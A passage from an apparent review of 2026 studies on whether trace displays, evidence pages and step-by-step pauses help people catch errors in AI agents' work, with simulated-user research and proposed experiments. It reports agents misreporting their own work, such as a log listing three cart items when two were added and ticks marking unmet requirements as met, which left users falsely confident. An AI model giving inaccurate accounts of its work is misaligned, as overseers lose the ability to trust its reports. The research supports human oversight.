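The sessions suggest why. People who were unsure tried several options to see what was there, and misremembered where they had seen a feature. The models picked the most likely option and had a complete record of every earlier screen. In one task, a participant saw two places that might hold a lesson about food and said they didn't know which to choose. A model identified the same two places, ranked them and continued without calling the choice confusing.

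Some of this comes from the instructions. With a simpler prompt, the models wandered almost at random, so Zhong and colleagues told them to list the possible actions and rate each one before choosing. That may have removed their confusion. Both models are also old, but there is no obvious reason to expect a more capable model to simulate a confused user better.

Asking the models directly about confusion worked better. In a second study, they rated how confusing each screen was as they went through the task. The odds that a person had trouble with a screen were 5.45 to 7.50 times as high for screens GPT-4 flagged as for those it passed, depending on the run. If people had trouble with 20% of the screens it passed, an odds ratio of 5.45 would mean they had trouble with about 58% of those it flagged. Gemini's ratios ranged from 2.22 to 5.48 in the results table, although the text gives the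 highest as 4.72. When the models saw single screens without the rest of the task, only two of six runs predicted people's trouble better than chance.

An evaluator can therefore use a model to suggest which steps to examine more closely. However, these ratios don't measure how many trouble spots the models missed, and the standard the models had to match came from ten people, eight of them aged 18 to 23.

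### Simulating what a user fails to notice

A model that processes the whole screen at once is an unrealistic substitute for a user who glances at it. *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulated user from separate parts, based partly on Norman's account of action. One part selects the regions of the screen that the user notices. The parts that interpret the situation and choose an action work only from those regions, while the part that carries out the chosen click sees the original image.

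The researchers compared the simulation with recordings of people using computers. It predicted the person's exact next action for 59.8% of 1,208 recorded actions, against 53.7% for an ordinary computer-using agent told to imitate a user. On a second set of 43 tasks, its sequences of actions were also closer to people's than the ordinary agent's. But a version of the ordinary agent that was allowed about as many model calls as the simulation came nearly as close to people's sequences, and the difference was not significant. On one measure, the simulation still differed from people about twice as much as people differed from one another.

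It is also unclear whether limited perception contributed to the results. Chi and colleagues detected no change when they gave the simulated user the full screen.

To rerun the hotel example with this design, an evaluator could put "many cities charge a tourist tax" into one simulated user's memory, leave it out of another's, and compare how the two interpret "€438". But the underlying language model already contains information about tourist taxes, and the researchers acknowledge that such information influences the simulation even when the simulated user's memory is empty. Users who have never heard of something may be the hardest to simulate, and they are often the ones an audit most needs to include.

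The evaluation also measured clicks and key presses, but an agent's user may make none for ten minutes. The user's belief at the end is what matters in that case, and matching someone's clicks is only indirect evidence of it. Everyone in the second set of recordings was sighted.

Beckefeld and Detjen's tool simulates one hotel booking, for a three-day business trip to Berlin, under different settings. The booking takes 399 simulated seconds with settings informed by research on ADHD, 389 with settings for dyslexia, and 373 with generic settings for comparison. They chose the underlying values by judgement and say the results don't predict how anyone would behave. A designer can still trace a difference between runs back to a step and ask whether the assumption behind it is right.

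### A comparison with real users

To test whether any of these stand-ins works for agents, researchers would have to compare its predictions with what users actually believe. They could adapt the belief test suggested for the Decision Node Audit, in which participants answer factual questions after runs with and without planted faults. Participants would watch each run while doing something else, as they would at home.

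The participants should differ in the ways that seem to matter. At a minimum, the study needs people who know about tourist taxes and people who don't, and each group should include both people who have used agents and people who haven't. The study also needs an interface that works with blind users' screen readers, and enough blind participants to draw conclusions about them separately.

Before seeing any answers, evaluators and language models would predict what share of each group would get each question wrong. Some would be given detailed personas and others a single sentence about the user. If the personas didn't make the predictions more accurate, they would not be worth the extra time. The faultless runs would also help identify evaluators who predict problems everywhere.

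This would take more participants than most of the studies above had. Suppose 30% of those who knew about the tax got the total wrong, compared with 60% of those who didn't. The researchers would need about 42 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

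## Whether seeing the steps helps people find errors

Most of the fixes suggested in these audits show the user more information, such as a price breakdown, a warning about who shares the calendar, or a log of the agent's steps. The assumption is that people who see more will catch more mistakes, but seeing more can also just reassure them. Several experiments from 2026 tested this assumption by giving people an agent's work that contained errors and comparing different ways of displaying it. In most of them, the gain in accuracy was small or uncertain.

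### Missing errors with the whole trace on screen

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its screen shows the plan, every action, a summary of each group of actions and a series of screenshots, and the user can watch the browser live.

The first study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents but had never used this one. They ran three tasks at once: putting a pizza in a restaurant's online cart, saving every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file, and working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The participant and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve.

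The aquarium errors were small but changed the answer. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct figure. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed that.

Many participants looked only at the final answer, or opened the trace only if the answer seemed wrong. Some saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." In the failed pizza order, the participant did read the log, but it recorded three items added to the cart when the cart held only two.

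Since length was an obvious problem, the second study tried three summaries, which the researchers prepared by hand. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct. They could also reply that they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as right for some tasks. The full trace remained available beside each summary:

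- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation:** a short written answer whose claims link to screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, and a list of assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Right judgments when the agent was wrong | Right judgments when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
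| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the specification may have scored best because its tasks were easier. The reasons people gave are more informative than the percentages. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this judgment because it shows a sensible sequence of actions, such as "search, compare, book, add to calendar" for the hotel booking, but not how well the agent carried out each one.

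### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Users could click on a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant lines and screenshots.

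Twelve new participants from a large technology company judged four finished tasks with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
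| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when they rightly accepted an answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new interface. The source of this gain can be calculated from the published averages. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions, so the whole gain came from the right answers. They wrongly rejected two of these with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

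The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who had missed an error were about 1.4 points less sure than people who had rightly accepted an answer. That doubt can prompt someone to look again. With the new interface, people were as sure of the wrong answers they accepted as of the right ones.

The researchers suggest that false ticks may have raised participants' confidence. To imitate a system that relies on the agent's trace, they ticked a requirement whenever the trace recorded it as met, even if that was false. One participant thought the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, and concluded that the results were correct.

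The study had only twelve participants, too few to settle much. The confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the interval for time spent catching errors includes no effect. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two conditions. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life.

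### Results from other displays

Three other studies compared an agent's usual display with one that organises its work differently.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested Trace2Flow, a program that turns a finished run into a workflow graph of connected steps. The user can rerun a step or open it to see its input and output. Twenty people who used agents at least weekly reviewed two or three runs each, on tasks such as screening CVs and sorting news articles. In some sessions they had only a chat window with a progress checklist and the results, and in others they also had the graph.

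Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tested *HANSEL*, a tool that picks out the web pages an agent's answer depended on and reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters in place and the relevant parts highlighted. Fourteen people from a university checked eight answers, four of them wrong, to questions such as what a family would save with a museum membership. They had to submit the correct answer, so someone who spotted a mistake but couldn't fix it counted as failing. The study compared HANSEL with a chat window that had source links, and both versions included the full trace.

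*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* tested an agent, PISTA, that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, it shows the formula and the cells involved, and the user can question or edit the step before the agent continues. Sixteen people, twelve of them graduate students, each did one financial task with PISTA and one with an equivalent agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

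| Display | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow graph | 7 of 23 sessions | 15 of 23 sessions | No figures for reviewing | No ratings |
| Live evidence pages | 42 of 56 answers | 46 of 56 answers | Fell from 168 s to 130 s for correct answers | Rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7 |
| Pauses at each step | 50% of requirements met | 53% of requirements met | No figures | More trust in interviews |

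Only the workflow graph produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy. The size of this gain is hard to interpret because every run that participants reviewed contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The graph may have helped people tell good runs from bad ones, or it may have made them more suspicious of all runs. The interviews favour the first explanation, since many of those who found an error could point to the place in the graph that revealed it.

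HANSEL's live pages saved participants time and effort, but participants corrected the agent's errors only slightly more often with them. When the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted a correct one in 19 of 28 cases with the pages and 17 of 28 without. They still rated HANSEL much higher for helping them identify problems, at 4.00 out of 5 compared with 2.57 without the pages. A team that relied on these ratings would overestimate how much the pages improved error detection.

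PISTA had a similar result. Participants preferred it and understood the agent's actions better, giving richer explanations of them. They detected 2.12 issues per session with it and 1.75 without it, but the paper reports no significance test, and the count includes issues that the tool itself flagged. The paper's claim that people caught errors they would have missed in a later review therefore rests mainly on what participants said in interviews.

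### Showing the choices an agent passed over

Some of the agent's choices aren't errors. In step 4 of the booking, two hotels met the request, and the agent took the one with the 24-hour deadline. A perfect record of what it did wouldn't show the user that another hotel was available.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, studied this with 48 people who knew some statistics but weren't experts. Participants considered questions such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Experts can defend several ways of analysing the same data, and these gave answers ranging from negative to positive. Participants saw either one analysis, which the researchers chose for its extreme result, or a chart of three or nine analyses with the choices behind each.

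The researchers asked for people's best estimate before and after, and calculated how far the displayed result had pulled it:

**Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate)**

Suppose someone expects no effect (0), and the agent reports an effect of 10. If they settle on 6, the weight is 6/10 = 0.6. If they settle on 2, it is 0.2.

People gave less weight to extreme results when they could see the alternatives, and their final estimates were closer to the middle of the range. They rarely thought of alternative analyses without help. Going from three analyses to nine brought diminishing returns, which is encouraging for designers with limited screen space. The extra analyses made the task feel more demanding.

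This is good evidence that showing alternatives reduces overreliance, here meaning adopting an agent's result more fully than the evidence warrants. It is only weak evidence about finding errors, because every analysis was defensible. Using the most extreme result for comparison, rather than a typical one, also probably made the benefit look larger. For the hotel user, though, "The other hotel allows free cancellation until two days before arrival" would be more useful than any description of how the agent chose.

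### The kind of error

The effect of the workflow graph depended heavily on what had gone wrong:

| Error in the run | Found without the graph | Found with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Sent two groups of news articles to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Never saved the separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Accepted a fictional place on a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Read the existing customer reviews but didn't use them to exclude duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

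The groups were very small, but the pattern makes sense. The first two errors changed the shape of the diagram. One participant saw branches leading to two spreadsheets and remarked, "There should be a third branch." A missing action is harder to see in a list of actions. The fictional place didn't change the diagram's shape, because the agent had done every step in the right order and misjudged one piece of content.

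The duplicate reviews error is the most similar to the tourist tax error. The hotel agent opened the page that listed the tax but left the tax out of the total, just as the other agent read the old reviews and then ignored them. A graph of the booking would show an arrow from the hotel's page to the calculation, but the user would have to notice that the calculation used only the room rate from that page. Most people who had the graph in the reviews case missed the equivalent omission.

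For this booking, HANSEL would instead reopen the hotel's page and probably highlight "€146 per night". An attentive user might see the tax on the same page, but the highlighting would draw their attention away from it. The user also probably wouldn't learn about the booking site that timed out, because Zhang and colleagues instruct HANSEL to discard failed connections and abandoned attempts. Discarding them is a sensible way to shorten a trace when the user wants to know where an answer came from, but not when they want to know how thorough the search was.

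HANSEL can clearly reveal one kind of omission, an answer given without a source. In one task, the agent answered from its general knowledge without consulting a suitable page. HANSEL would show an empty space in place of an evidence page for that answer, which would warn users that the source was missing.

Auditors should therefore match the repair to the error they find. A diagram can help when the agent skipped a step or sent something to the wrong place, and showing alternatives can help when it made a choice on the user's behalf. For an omitted charge, the most reliable repair is probably still an automatic check of the total before payment, so that the user doesn't have to notice the omission.

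### Evidence or the agent's account

A display can repeat the agent's claims or show evidence that the user can check them against. In the pizza order, the log was the agent's own account, which the user could check against the cart. The green ticks were also the agent's account, although they looked like the result of an inspection.

Wu and colleagues recorded people's checking methods. People were right most often when they compared sources, for example by checking the output against the request or rerunning a step to see whether it gave the same result. They were right in 17 of 23 such sessions, including 11 of the 13 in which they also had the graph. People who looked at the output and the graph separately were right in four of eight sessions. Those who looked only at the output were right in one of ten, and those who looked only at the graph were right in neither of two.

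People chose how to check, so these figures don't prove that comparing sources caused the better judgments. Careful people may both compare more and judge better. But the graph helped very little when people didn't compare it with anything.

HANSEL seems to count against this explanation, since it supplied live evidence but barely changed accuracy. This is probably because people in its comparison group got the same evidence with more work. They followed source links, returned to the answer and opened the browser again, and some redid the search from the start, so HANSEL made checking easier for people who would have checked anyway. In the graph study, the chat window showed people the outputs but gave them no comparable way to inspect what had passed between the steps, so the graph gave them more new information.

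Faster checking could still improve accuracy in everyday use, where a user who needs three minutes to check an answer may not bother. None of these experiments tests that, because participants knew their job was to check, and in the HANSEL study a researcher was present throughout.

Live evidence can also produce false confidence. Some HANSEL users checked the pages only to see whether the agent had taken the expected actions, and accepted the answer without asking whether those actions were right. Average confidence rose by more than a point on the seven-point scale, a large increase given the small and uncertain gain in accuracy.

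### Checking during the task or afterwards

The PISTA paper argues that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better ways of reviewing finished work aren't enough. This is a good point about repair, because someone who catches a wrong formula when the agent writes it can fix it before later steps depend on it. In the hotel booking, a display at the end comes too late to stop the four emails.

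The PISTA experiment can't isolate the effect of timing because PISTA adds pauses, formulas, explanations and suggested questions together, while the comparison agent gave only a summary at the end. A fairer test of timing would show users the same formulas and explanations after the agent had finished the work.

Early involvement doesn't guarantee better judgment. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* cites a study by He and colleagues (2025), who found that plausible but flawed plans easily misled users. Early involvement also may not suit the way people work. Wu and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026), in which developers did little monitoring while coding agents ran and more checking afterwards.

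In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou and colleagues (2026) model how often an agent should stop for confirmation. According to Wu and colleagues, frequent stops interrupt the work and require effort, while a single check at the end lets errors accumulate and makes recovery harder.

A simplified formula, which is an illustration and not Zhou and colleagues' model, shows the tradeoff between time spent checking and time spent repeating steps. Suppose a task has n steps, and the user checks after every k of them. Each check takes c seconds. Each step takes t seconds and goes wrong with probability p. If the user finds an error, the agent repeats the k steps since the last check and gets them right.

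**Expected extra time = nc/k + nt[1 − (1 − p)^k]**

The first term is the time spent checking. The second is the expected time spent repeating work, and the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the k steps went wrong. For 12 steps of 30 seconds each, a 5% chance of error per step and 20 seconds per check, the results are:

| When the user checks | Checking | Repeated work | Total |
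|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 240 s | 18 s | 258 s |
| After every four steps | 60 s | 67 s | 127 s |
| Only at the end | 20 s | 165 s | 185 s |

Total time is lowest here with three checks. Fewer would be better if the agent were more reliable or each check took longer, and more would be better if steps took longer to repeat.

The formula assumes that people find every error when they check, but the experiments don't support this. If people caught 54% of faulty stretches of work, the rate at which Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues' participants caught wrong answers, three checks would still leave an unnoticed error in about 23% of tasks. Checking after every step would leave about 24%, so the extra interruptions would not help. In practice, a short stretch of work is probably easier to check than a long one, which may be the best argument for PISTA's approach. Someone would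 need to measure how much easier it is.

The calculation also assumes that the agent can repeat every step. It is worth stopping before a step the agent can't reverse, such as notifying the four colleagues, even if stopping takes more time on average.

### Stopping without noticing

People sometimes check too little without realizing it. In the study of the three summaries, some participants believed they had checked thoroughly although they had missed relevant information. In the later study with the ticks, people often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The hotel user might likewise multiply €146 by three, get €438, and feel that they had verified the price.

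A participant in the graph study compared reviewing an agent's output to reading a bank statement, where you trust the summary without checking each entry. The participant had seen three CVs in the folder and three rows in the results, one marked as a fit, and assumed the task was done, but the agent had wrongly accepted the fictional location.

Seeing an agent's steps can lead people to check them less. One PISTA user trusted the agent more because its steps were visible, and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". That would be reasonable if PISTA had made the steps more reliable, but it had only made them easier to see. Another participant reported checking everything by hand and trusting the agent more as a result. Two people are too few to show which reaction is more common.

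The PISTA paper cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that people rely on AI less blindly when an explanation makes checking easier, but tend to accept the output when checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth. It also cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) on "cognitive forcing", designs that make people think before they accept an answer. These designs reduced overreliance, but people preferred the less demanding systems, even though they performed worse with them.

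This is a serious problem for audits that measure satisfaction. A checkpoint that makes users compare the total with their limit might help them notice the tax but get poor ratings, while one with a large green tick might get good ratings even though users miss the tax.

All of these studies were also single sessions, most about an hour long. They can't show what happens after an agent has been right every time for a month, when users have the least reason to check and are probably most likely to miss an error.

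### What to measure after a fix

A team that has added a price breakdown or a warning to its agent can use the belief test suggested for the Decision Node Audit, which includes runs without errors and confidence ratings. The team should report results for faulty and faultless runs separately, because overall accuracy can rise when people accept more good work, as it did with the green ticks, even if they miss as many errors as before. It should also report confidence separately for right and wrong judgments.

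The team should record several other things:

- **The reason for a rejection.** A user who cancels the hotel because they dislike the neighbourhood hasn't found the tax.
- **Whether they noticed in time.** Finding the short cancellation deadline after it has passed should count as a failure.
- **Total effort.** This includes the time people spend outside the agent's window, such as redoing the search in a browser.
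- **Unprompted checking.** The team should find out how often people open the evidence when nobody has asked them to verify anything.

Satisfaction is worth measuring as well, because people will turn off a checkpoint they hate. It just can't stand in for the other measures.

### An experiment to settle the dispute

The existing studies change too many things at once to show whether evidence or timing matters more. A better experiment would vary the two separately. Some participants would see the agent's own account of its work, and others would see evidence such as the hotel's page listing all charges. Half of each group would see this before payment and half after the booking was complete. A fifth group would get only the final message. The displays should be about equally long so that differences in reading time don't affect the result.

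Most runs should contain no errors, because people who expect one every time will check more closely than they would at home. The remaining runs should contain several kinds of error, such as an omitted tax, a skipped booking site, a room for the wrong number of people and an unexpected email. Participants should have other work to do while the agent runs, and should lose part of a bonus if they accept a bad booking. The experiment should last several weeks to show whether people keep checking once the display is familiar.

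The study would mainly measure the share of errors that people catch while they can still prevent or reverse them. Suppose people start by catching 54% and an increase to 70% would be worthwhile. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, the researchers would need about 140 people per display, each judging one faulty run. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues had 24 judgments of wrong answers for each display, from 12 people.

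If people found more errors with evidence than with the agent's account, both before and after payment, designers should focus on showing sources. If a pause helped people regardless of what it displayed, the position of the checkpoint would matter more than its contents. If neither evidence nor a pause helped much more than the final message, the money would be better spent on programs that check the agent's work before anyone sees it.
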